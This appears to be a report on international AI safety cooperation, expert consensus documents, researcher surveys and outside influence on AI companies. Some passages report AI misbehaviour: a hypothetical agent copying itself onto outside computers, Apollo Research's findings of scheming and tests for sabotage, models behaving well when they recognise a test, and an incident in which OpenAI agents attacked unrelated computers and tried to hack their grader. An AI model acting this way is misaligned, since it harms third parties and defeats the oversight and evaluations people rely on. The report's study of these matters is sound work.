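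By the definitions above, the dialogues are mostly coordination, because the participants sign agreed statements and then return to their own laboratories. The dialogues could influence governments as Pugwash did, through scientists who also advise ministers. But the participants were already concerned enough about extreme risks from AI to travel to the meetings, so their agreement shows that concern exists in both countries, but not how common it is.

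### Joint tests, without China

Government AI safety institutes collaborate through an international network, formed in November 2024, that does not include China. It now has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The network's first joint test, in November 2024, was a pilot that used two sets of testing software, Inspect from Britain and Moonshot from Singapore. The second test examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second test, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. No single institute could do this work well, because few employ people who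 can judge answers in both Korean and Swahili.

A third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information among its subjects. The exercise was meant more to find good ways of testing agents than to rank particular models. UK AISI names the same nine participants as it does for the language test. The United States is the only member of the network missing from both lists.

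In December 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" from the network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Britain took over as coordinator, as UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) reported. The new name describes the network's existing work, and it lets a government belong without endorsing any view about how dangerous AI is. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network presents the change as a decision to concentrate on the science behind testing.

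The Americans became more active at about the same time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) hosted the other members in San Diego that month to discuss automated tests. In a statement published by its parent agency, NIST, CAISI said the resulting preliminary consensus reflected many of its own efforts and promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST, 2026). So national interests enter the process even among friendly countries.

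By July 2026 the network had turned its discussions into a guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which begins with how to define a test's purpose and choose suitable tests. It is the kind of shared protocol that Bucknall and colleagues rate as the safest to develop with a rival. UK AISI (2026) has published it online, so Chinese testers can follow it too, although they did not help the network's members write it.

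Singapore does bring the two sides together. It belongs to the network, is on good terms with both Washington and Beijing, and in May 2026 held the research exchange that led to the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). The *Consensus* lists people from Fudan University, Zhejiang University and Huawei, as well as one from Japan's safety institute.

### What Chinese organisations say

Chinese officials present their country as a willing partner. On 28 September 2026 foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China had always taken a constructive and responsible part in the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua, the state news agency. He wanted the United Nations to be at the centre of that governance, and said that China was ready to keep talking to the United States through an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. He linked that dialogue to relations based on respect, fairness and equality,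 which suggests that Beijing values it partly as a sign of equal status.

The emphasis on the United Nations differs from American policy. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a large international session on AI governance in 2026 in which the United States took part only at working level. The American representative talked about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. More than 1,500 written submissions came in before the session. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help for countries to develop their own skills and systems) first, while most other groups put safety first.

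A think tank under China's industry ministry has drawn up voluntary safety commitments, which seventeen Chinese companies were the first to sign. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing risks from frontier models, with "red lines" for unacceptable dangers and "yellow lines" for early warnings. China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, brings together several universities and laboratories.

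These documents show that Chinese institutions discuss the same dangers in similar terms. Their publication doesn't show that anyone follows them, and the same is true of Western companies' promises. Readers also can't tell how freely the institutions wrote them, since universities and companies in China cannot openly contradict the government on national security.

### The case against sharing

American opponents of cooperation think the United States is safer if it stays ahead in AI, though they do not usually deny that AI is dangerous. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called a technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. On this view, a joint project that shortens the lead makes Americans less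 safe even if it produces excellent research.

Security critics also doubt that anyone can separate safety from capability, because a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably is as useful to an army or a censor as to a hospital. They also point out that the exchange is lopsided, since an American professor can refuse to help the Pentagon, while a Chinese professor is subject to a 2017 law that requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. China also has an official policy of "military-civil fusion", which is meant to make civilian research available to the armed forces.

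Several kinds of restriction follow from this reasoning, including export controls that deny China the most advanced chips and are openly meant to protect the American lead in AI. By November 2026 the best Nvidia chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence was the H200, which Bessent called second-tier. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the controls again to cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

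Since 2020 the United States has used visa rules to refuse entry to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that it associates with military-civil fusion. An AI safety researcher from such a university may be unable to attend a workshop in California, whatever its topic.

Research-security rules apply to work already under way. Academics are typically asked to consider whether others could misuse the results, whether a foreign partner has military links, and whether that partner is on a sanctions list. They may also have to check their subject against the Commerce Control List, which sets out the goods, software and technology that need a licence. The American and Chinese governments renewed their agreement on scientific cooperation in December 2024 but confined it to basic research, leaving out critical technologies such as AI.

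Supporters of cooperation can reasonably argue that they need not oppose the chip controls. The controls restrict computing power, which is not needed to agree on a definition of an AI accident. Verification might even help enforce the controls, since a method for proving where chips are would serve both purposes.

They can also reply that most AI safety research is already public. A Chinese laboratory can read *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* without an American co-author. Banning joint work on published topics denies the rival only what researchers learn from each other in person. That can be a lot, because much of the skill in this subject lies in getting experiments to run, but it is far less than all of the research.

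Bucknall and colleagues add that the existing rules are based mostly on who the partner is and very little on the particular technology. A professor who wants to work with a Chinese colleague on watermarks for AI-generated pictures goes through much the same checks as one who wants to study cyberattacks. Better rules would also take the project into account.

These replies do not answer the critics' best point, which is that nobody can be sure in advance which safety research will turn out to be useful for something else, as human feedback did. Bucknall and colleagues concede that safeguards which seem adequate while a technology looks harmless can fail later, and they mention nuclear research before governments made it secret. This favours starting with narrow projects whose results both sides would be content to publish. Refusing all joint projects until their safety is certain would leave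 a country with no tested way of checking an agreement when it wants one.

### Official talks in 2026

The American and Chinese governments had done little together on AI before 2026. Their leaders first discussed it at a summit in 2023, and officials held one dedicated meeting in Geneva in May 2024.

Contact between the US and China resumed through trade negotiations. On 20 September 2026, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. They kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the AI session at these talks the first under the trade mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

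Xi was then in Washington on a state visit, and by the end of it the two governments had agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a communication channel for incidents. Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' announcements together, and they are nearly identical. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would come "by" November. The Chinese government called it AI and said "in" November, as did Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

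The agreement left open how the channel would work in practice. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Bessent had told an audience in New York that the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before their release and how to keep them under human oversight.

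Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This appears to go well beyond the 2024 nuclear agreement, but Bessent referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". The second wording would exclude many smaller strikes. AsiaOne's article doesn't mention any means of checking compliance or the dialogue session due that month.

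At the same meeting, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips also continued. Bessent thought the two countries could compete and cooperate at the same time. The United States and the Soviet Union did both when they measured each other's bombs.

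Treasury and trade officials have led these talks, and they can agree that a channel should exist without knowing what should go through it. Suppose a Chinese company finds one of its agents copying itself onto outside computers and shuts it down within an hour. Someone has to decide whether that counts as an incident, how quickly the company must report it, and how much of the technical record the other country may see. Bucknall and colleagues proposed in 2025 that rivals work out a common definition of an AI incident and rules for reporting one. This work is among the least risky things the two countries' scientists could do together, and the channel will be of little use until somebody does it.

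## Expert consensus in joint reports, research agendas and open letters

Scientists who want to show how far they agree about AI usually publish an assessment, a research agenda or an appeal. An assessment sums up the evidence on what AI systems can do and what harm they may cause. A research agenda lists the problems its contributors most want people to study. An appeal is a request for action, signed by its supporters.

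Joint reports, research agendas and open letters don't measure expert opinion directly. Experts writing a joint report can agree to call a question open even if one of them puts the chance of losing control of AI at 1% and another at 50%. Two researchers can both ask for better tests of deception even if one doubts that AI systems will ever scheme against their developers and the other is sure they will. A signature on an open letter shows only that someone was willing to support that text in public, and nobody counts the people who read it and declined to sign.

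### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 agreed to support a joint report on the science of advanced AI, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. The UK government (2025) has agreed with the other countries to provide the secretariat until they find a permanent international home for it. An interim version of the report came out in May 2024, followed by the first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), to which 96 experts contributed. More than 100 contributed to the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Both editions cover general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and neither recommends policies.

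Governments nominate advisers for the report, but Bengio, as chair, appoints its writers. Each country invited to Bletchley can name one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, as can the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Bengio also appoints a group of senior advisers. There were more than 30 writers in 2026. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The panel, the senior advisers and reviewers from companies and civil society then comment on a full draft.

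The rules for the first report, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), let the chair decide the scope, the writers and the final wording. He and the secretariat must try to bring the panel to agreement. If they fail, he decides, and panel members who still object can ask for their views to appear in a footnote or an appendix. The rules don't give writers or senior advisers this option. The chair has ultimate responsibility for the report, although its disclaimer states that it does not necessarily represent his views.

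The contributors to the 2025 edition wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", about what AI can do, how dangerous it is and how to reduce the danger. They hoped the report would help bring about more agreement.

The panel includes both scientists and officials. In 2025 China's nominee was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, while the American nominee, Saif Khan, worked at the Department of Commerce. Officials can explain what a government will find useful, but their comments are weaker evidence of what researchers think.

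The United States is the only country on the 2025 panel that is missing from the 2026 list. American officials commented on earlier drafts of the second report but declined to back the final version. Bengio and colleagues still describe the nominees as coming from "over 30 countries and international organisations". The total is 32, made up of 29 countries and three organisations, but the phrase could easily be misread as more than 30 countries. A nomination does not mean that a government endorses the findings.

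Giving one person the final decision makes the report faster to produce. Work on the first edition stopped on 5 December 2024. OpenAI then announced early results for its o3 model, which did much better than any earlier model on several hard tests. Before the report came out in January, Bengio added a note saying that the risk assessments predated these results, that progress might be speeding up, and that one of the results had surprised him. The note would probably have missed publication if 30 governments had needed to approve it.

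Bengio and his colleagues narrowed the 2026 International AI Safety Report to "emerging risks", those that arise with the most capable systems. They dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which all had their own sections in 2025, on the grounds that other bodies cover them, above all a new UN panel. The narrower scope may also make agreement easier, since the writers no longer have to weigh catastrophic risks against harms that people already suffer.

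### The UN panel and the climate panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess the opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside military use. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 of them, with no more than two of any nationality. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, after the United States asked for a recorded vote, according to *UN Launches Global AI Panel with 40 Experts*. The members then elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

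Less than four months later, on 1 July, they published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). It covers topics from farming and schools to child safety and autonomous AI agents. The members claim "broad consensus" but don't expect any member to endorse every point. They also affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "not unanimous".

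Guterres was less guarded at the launch, where he said that "the science is here" and told governments not to wait, as Global Issues reported in *‘The science is here’* (2026). The panel had described a dilemma in which governments need evidence before they decide but may get it too late to act. The call to act was his own, since the panel's mandate keeps it from prescribing policy.

*Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (United Nations University, 2025) notes that people often compare the AI panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The two bodies differ in how much power governments have over the text. Scientists write the IPCC's full reports and draft a short summary for policymakers, which government delegates must approve line by line by consensus. The scientists can refuse any change that contradicts the full report.

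This procedure lets governments remove material from the summary. In Berlin in 2014, delegates cut figures showing emissions by country income group, because some governments feared the grouping would be used against them in treaty talks. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. But a government that has approved every line of a summary will find it hard to dismiss the findings later. No government has approved either AI report in this way.

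| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the experts | The chair picks writers; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes; the General Assembly appoints | Scientists on the IPCC's governing bureaus, mostly from government nominations |
| Who has the last word | The chair | The 40 members | Government delegates, with the scientists' agreement |
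| What happens to dissent | Panel members may have it noted | Members need not endorse every point | Delegates negotiate until nobody objects |

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an intermediate arrangement, in which an advisory council would approve the UN panel's reports. The council could have changed the wording by a two-thirds majority, with dissenting opinions noted. This rule would have prevented one or two governments from blocking a sentence but allowed a large bloc to rewrite it. The United Nations chose to give the panel more independence and says the panel's findings need no UN review or approval.

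### The two Singapore agendas

The Singapore Consensus is a research agenda that its organisers published in 2025 and updated in July 2026. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) came out of a one-day conference, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) followed a two-day meeting.

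| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 26 April | 18–19 May |
| Participants | over 100, from 11 countries | over 100, from 13 countries |
| Committee | 8 people | 14 people |
| Research areas | risk assessment, development, control | the same three, plus societal resilience |
| Companion report | none | managing the risks of AI agents |

Risk assessment covers methods for estimating how likely and how severe a harm is. Development means building systems that do what their designers specified, and control means watching them in use and stepping in when something goes wrong. Societal resilience means preparing the rest of society for failures and misuse, for example by patching software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

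The first edition covered resilience briefly in its section on control. The 2026 contributors gave it its own section because misuse and accidents had increased, which they took as a sign that prevention alone was not enough. They also moved monitoring of the wider AI industry into that section and added work on reporting incidents and identifying AI agents.

Before the 2025 conference, the planning committee drafted a text based on the International AI Safety Report and earlier research agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British safety institute. All participants received the draft, and the writers revised it several times after written comments and discussion in person, aiming to keep the points of "broad consensus". The 2026 edition went through much the same process. Neither edition describes a vote, so readers can't tell whether everyone in the room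 supported an item or merely no one strongly objected to it.

All eight members of the first committee stayed on for the second edition. They were Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley, Max Tegmark, Tegan Maharaj, Luke Ong of Singapore, and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. The six new members included Andrew Yao, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, the American companies' industry body. Their addition gave Chinese institutions and the forum more say over the draft.

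The contributors in 2026 included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. Few other documents about AI safety name people from so many competing companies. They all took part as individuals, so an Alibaba engineer could help write that openly released models need safeguards that users can't remove without committing Alibaba to anything. Officials from Singapore, Britain, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and India also contributed, but the list includes nobody from the US federal government.

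The personal capacity clause makes it easier for such people to speak, but the result is a less useful guide to what the companies will do. The meeting's value probably lies more in the shared vocabulary. Song and colleagues defined terms such as "alignment" and "control" for use in their text, without claiming that their definitions were better than anyone else's. Engineers who had used the same words differently for years could then discuss a problem without first agreeing on what to call it.

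Experts can agree on a long list of priorities more easily than on a short one. The 2026 agenda names urgent work in seven policy areas, from child safety and mental health to cyberattacks and loss of control, but does not divide a budget between them. If a funder asked the contributors to split $100 million, someone who expects AI systems to escape human control and someone who worries about sexual deepfakes would probably propose very different sums, even though the agenda covers both subjects.

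### Three appeals

The 2015 letter from Puerto Rico asked for little more than research. The best-known appeals since then have gone further.

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, and to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would check. It called on governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first signatories, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed.

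In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed by the time it came out, including Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The company heads had not signed the letter in March, and this statement included no demand that would have stopped their work.

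In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued another public appeal, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support for developing it and "broad scientific consensus" that this could be done safely. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed, as did Prince Harry, the Republican strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama. These signatories were unusually diverse politically, but most of them have no expertise in AI. The heads of the three companies did not sign.

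Who signs a letter depends heavily on what it asks for. The company leaders signed a statement about extinction but not the calls for a pause or a ban. Signing also commits people to little. Musk signed the pause letter in the same month that he registered his own AI company, xAI.

A missing signature is just as hard to interpret, because the critics of the pause letter had little in common in their objections. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, was wrongly listed as a signatory and said he disagreed with the letter's premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too little. Timnit Gebru and three co-authors, whose research the letter cited, objected that it focused on imagined future dangers and ignored the people AI companies were already harming.

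### What surveys of researchers find

A survey can, at least in principle, count the people who disagree. The best-known series is run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Its 2022 survey found a typical estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction or something similarly severe. For its next survey, in 2023, the group wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. It received 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15% (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

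The survey randomly assigned each respondent one of several versions of the question about extinction. One version asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 1,321 answers to this version. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high numbers.

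In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked a different question and got a seemingly opposite answer. They invited researchers to write down the one thing about AI that worried them most, and only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and lost jobs (7%). Another 4% named alignment and control, which the team counted separately from existential risk, though many people who fear extinction fear it for that reason.

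The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is happening now. The answers to O'Donovan and colleagues' question are good evidence that extinction doesn't dominate most researchers' thinking, but not that researchers consider it impossible. O'Donovan and colleagues also found that 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

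Each team has criticised the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues think asking for a probability treats researchers as if they could see the future, and hides how uncertain they are. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, replies in *FAQ* that governments have to act on some guess about the future anyway. She adds that the answers disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. Grace gives the rival survey's response rate as 4%, while its organisers give 7.6%.

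Both figures are right. The London team sent 99,516 invitations. People started 7,595 questionnaires (7.6%) and finished 5,318 (5.3%). The team excluded people who had not ticked the consent box and analysed 4,260 responses (4.3%). AI Impacts got a higher response rate partly because it paid its respondents, many of them $50.

Low response rates matter here for the same reason as in surveys of fellowship graduates. About half of the AI Impacts respondents gave a figure of 5% or more. Among all the invited researchers, the share could range from 7.5%, if none of the 85% who didn't answer would have given such a figure, to 92.5%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but if a third of those who didn't answer would have given such a figure, the share would be 36% instead of half.

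Grace argues reasonably that the bias is smaller than this. The invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey. The most convincing evidence is that the median was also 5% among people who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the result did not come from especially worried people answering in greater numbers.

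Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined to take part in the survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already expected doom. Grace points out that half of the respondents got a question about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. Her own tests have shown that small changes in wording can shift the answers, which is why the survey includes several differently worded questions about the same thing.

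O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. In a survey of 475 members of Dietterich's association, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce human-level general intelligence. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and found that they, like the public, wanted more regulation.

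The newest results from AI Impacts are from its 2024 survey. The group titled its summary *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and added "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The London team collected its answers in June and July 2024. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the tasks would have become 16 to 128 times longer between July 2024 and November 2026. Researchers' answers may have changed since the surveys.

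### How much the word "consensus" can bear

Many of the same people organise these documents. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, sat on both Singapore committees and signed all three appeals. Russell, Yao and Zhang advise on the Safety Report and helped lead the Singapore process. Sören Mindermann was scientific lead of the first Safety Report and a writing coordinator for both Singapore editions. Agreement between the documents is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

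Survey results can depend heavily on who chooses to take part. Before an event on existential risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. The median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the gap to the audience having chosen to come, though the wording and the year also differed. Meetings on AI safety attract worried people in the same way.

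The organisers of the Safety Report can answer that they brought in sceptics. Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser to both editions, and Sayash Kapoor, a writer on both, argue that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread slowly and stay under human control. Dietterich, who refused to fill in the survey, is also a senior adviser. Their presence makes it harder to dismiss the report as the work of one camp. But Bengio decides the final wording, and because of the disclaimer, readers cannot tell which passages these advisers accept.

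Vague wording can hide the remaining disagreement. The Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it alongside someone who put it at 90%. The Center kept it short so that people with different views of AI could openly share one concern. That was a fair aim, since some researchers had been afraid to mention extinction at all. The wording becomes misleading only when someone cites the signatures as proof that experts expect a disaster.

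There is no consensus on the size of the danger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates that range from less than 0.01% for LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Hinton at 10–20% and Bengio at 20%. Some of these estimates refer to extinction and others to a permanent loss of control, but different definitions can hardly explain a gap of almost ten thousand times. LeCun and Bengio have known each other's arguments for years, so more discussion may not lead them to agree.

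On its page for *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the Singapore Conference on AI calls the agenda a "living document" that is still open to comments, which is more cautious than the title suggests. It also says the aim was to "demonstrate substantial consensus" about which research matters. Participants who set out to demonstrate agreement have a reason to leave out whatever divides them. This is less of a problem for a list of research topics than for an estimate of risk, because even a sceptic like LeCun could want better tests of AI systems.

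The 2025 statement on superintelligence gives consensus a much larger role, because the ban it proposes could not end until scientists broadly agreed that the technology was safe. The statement includes no method for measuring that agreement. A committee could draft a declaration and invite a hundred experts to comment, or a survey team could write to 20,000 researchers and hear back from 3,000. These methods could easily produce opposite answers, and companies with billions of dollars at stake would have a strong incentive to dispute which one counted.

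## Influence on what AI companies research

Scientists can publish joint reports and sign open letters without any AI company changing its plans. Influence on a company is a counterfactual effect: the difference between what its researchers did and what they would have done without the protest, proposal or finding in question. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so a claim of influence has to rest on indirect evidence. Four tests help:

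1. **Timing.** The company changed course after the outsiders acted, and soon enough for a link to be plausible.
2. **Stated reasons.** The people who made the decision gave the outsiders' work as a reason.
3. **A traceable route.** Particular people, documents or meetings carried the idea into the company.
4. **Rival explanations.** Profit, regulation, an accident or a competitor's move would probably not have produced the same change.

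The fourth test matters most, because a claim can pass the other three even if the company would have done the same thing anyway. Outside pressure can also influence a company by making it act sooner. If a company adopts a safety test a year earlier than it otherwise would have, the effect is one extra year of testing.

### The protest at Google

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and to promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About 4,000 eventually signed, and around a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google's head of cloud computing told staff that the company would not renew the contract. Six days later Pichai published a set of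 AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms.

This case passes the tests better than most. Google did roughly what the employees had asked for, within about two months, and no law or competitor was pushing it to give up the contract. Pichai didn't credit the protest when he announced the principles, but the cloud chief reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. The main rival explanation is that Google dropped the contract because it was small, but Google expected it to lead to much larger ones.

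The protest changed Google more than it changed military AI. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Google's principles still allowed plenty of military work. In February 2025 Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue, which had lasted less than seven years. Demis Hassabis and a colleague justified the change by citing a global competition for AI leadership and arguing that democracies should lead in AI. By then the staff had also lost some of their leverage, since Google had laid off many people in 2023 and fired about 50 in 2024 after protests over a contract with the Israeli government.

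Most of the Maven protesters were not AI safety researchers, and they objected to helping with war rather than to the risk of losing control of AI. Their protest is therefore good evidence that employees can influence a company, but weak evidence about the AI safety field's influence.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which a company sets out which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, the company might promise not to release a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon until it has safeguards that prevent this use.

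METR, then known as ARC Evals, helped to develop this idea under the name "responsible scaling policies". It had already been refining the idea and promoting it to companies when Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. ARC Evals published its general proposal a week later. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR has since tracked what the companies' policies have in common, most recently in December 2025.

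Government pressure is a strong alternative explanation for the later frameworks. Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, 16 companies promised frameworks at the Seoul summit in 2024, and California made them compulsory for the largest developers in 2025. The companies would probably have had to publish something even without the evaluators. The evaluators' influence is easier to see in the frameworks' design, which requires particular safeguards when a model reaches particular abilities.

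A company's safety framework influences its research only while the company follows it, and the company can rewrite it. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. In early 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safety measures fell behind, and began publishing regular risk reports instead.

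Those reports gave evaluators a new way to influence what a company says about its research. METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 report on AI systems doing AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material METR had, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) published the original and updated reviews together and said it expected Anthropic to change the public report along the lines METR had anticipated in the updated review. The only effect may be a better-argued report, but outsiders can compare the documents.

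### Methods that companies adopted

Some safety methods that began outside AI companies are now part of the companies' ordinary work. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model can complete about half the time. OpenAI lists this measure among the outside evaluations it arranged for GPT-5, and says it has supported such evaluations since GPT-4.

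Apollo Research did something similar for scheming. In December 2024 it reported that several of the six frontier models it tested could scheme if testers pushed them hard enough to pursue a goal. According to its *Scheming research*, by July 2026 Apollo was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, including pre-release versions, for strategic deception and sabotage. Apollo's influence here was direct, because it ran the tests itself. OpenAI had commercial reasons to find out whether its models deceive people, so it might have developed such tests anyway, but it would then have been assessing its own models.

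A method can also spread because it is cheap. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler relative of reinforcement learning from human feedback. It doesn't need a separate reward model. In the formula that predicts which of two answers a person will prefer, DPO replaces an answer's score *r* with

β × ln(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the original model)

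where β is a constant that controls how far the new model may drift from the original. Engineers can then train the model directly on people's choices. Meta used DPO for its Llama 3 models in 2024 and explained that it needed less computing than the main alternative and gave better results. Academics clearly influenced Meta's research here, and Meta said why. But its reasons were cost and performance, so this doesn't show that Meta was willing to give anything up for safety.

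Non-profits' general claims about their own influence are much harder to assess. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* says the group's research has "influenced safety practices at major AI labs" but doesn't name a practice or a company. The evidence of influence is better for FAR.AI's discovery that Gemini would help manipulate people into endorsing violence, because Google later reduced that behaviour.

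### Letting outsiders in

Until recently, evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and it may behave well because it recognises a test. The danger also depends on the company's own monitoring, which outsiders can't judge by sending questions to a model. Researchers had been making parts of this argument since at least January 2024.

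Outside evaluators made some progress in getting access to AI companies' models before the summer of 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. In the Hugging Face incident that followed, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators, whom he compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he wanted more caution because of the incident and the speed at which AI was helping to build better AI.

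The timing suggests that the evaluators' arguments were not enough by themselves. They had asked for deeper access for more than two years, and the promise came within weeks of a frightening accident. Anthropic could have responded by hiring more security staff, but it chose an arrangement that evaluators had already worked out, and Amodei named METR as an example of who should carry it out.

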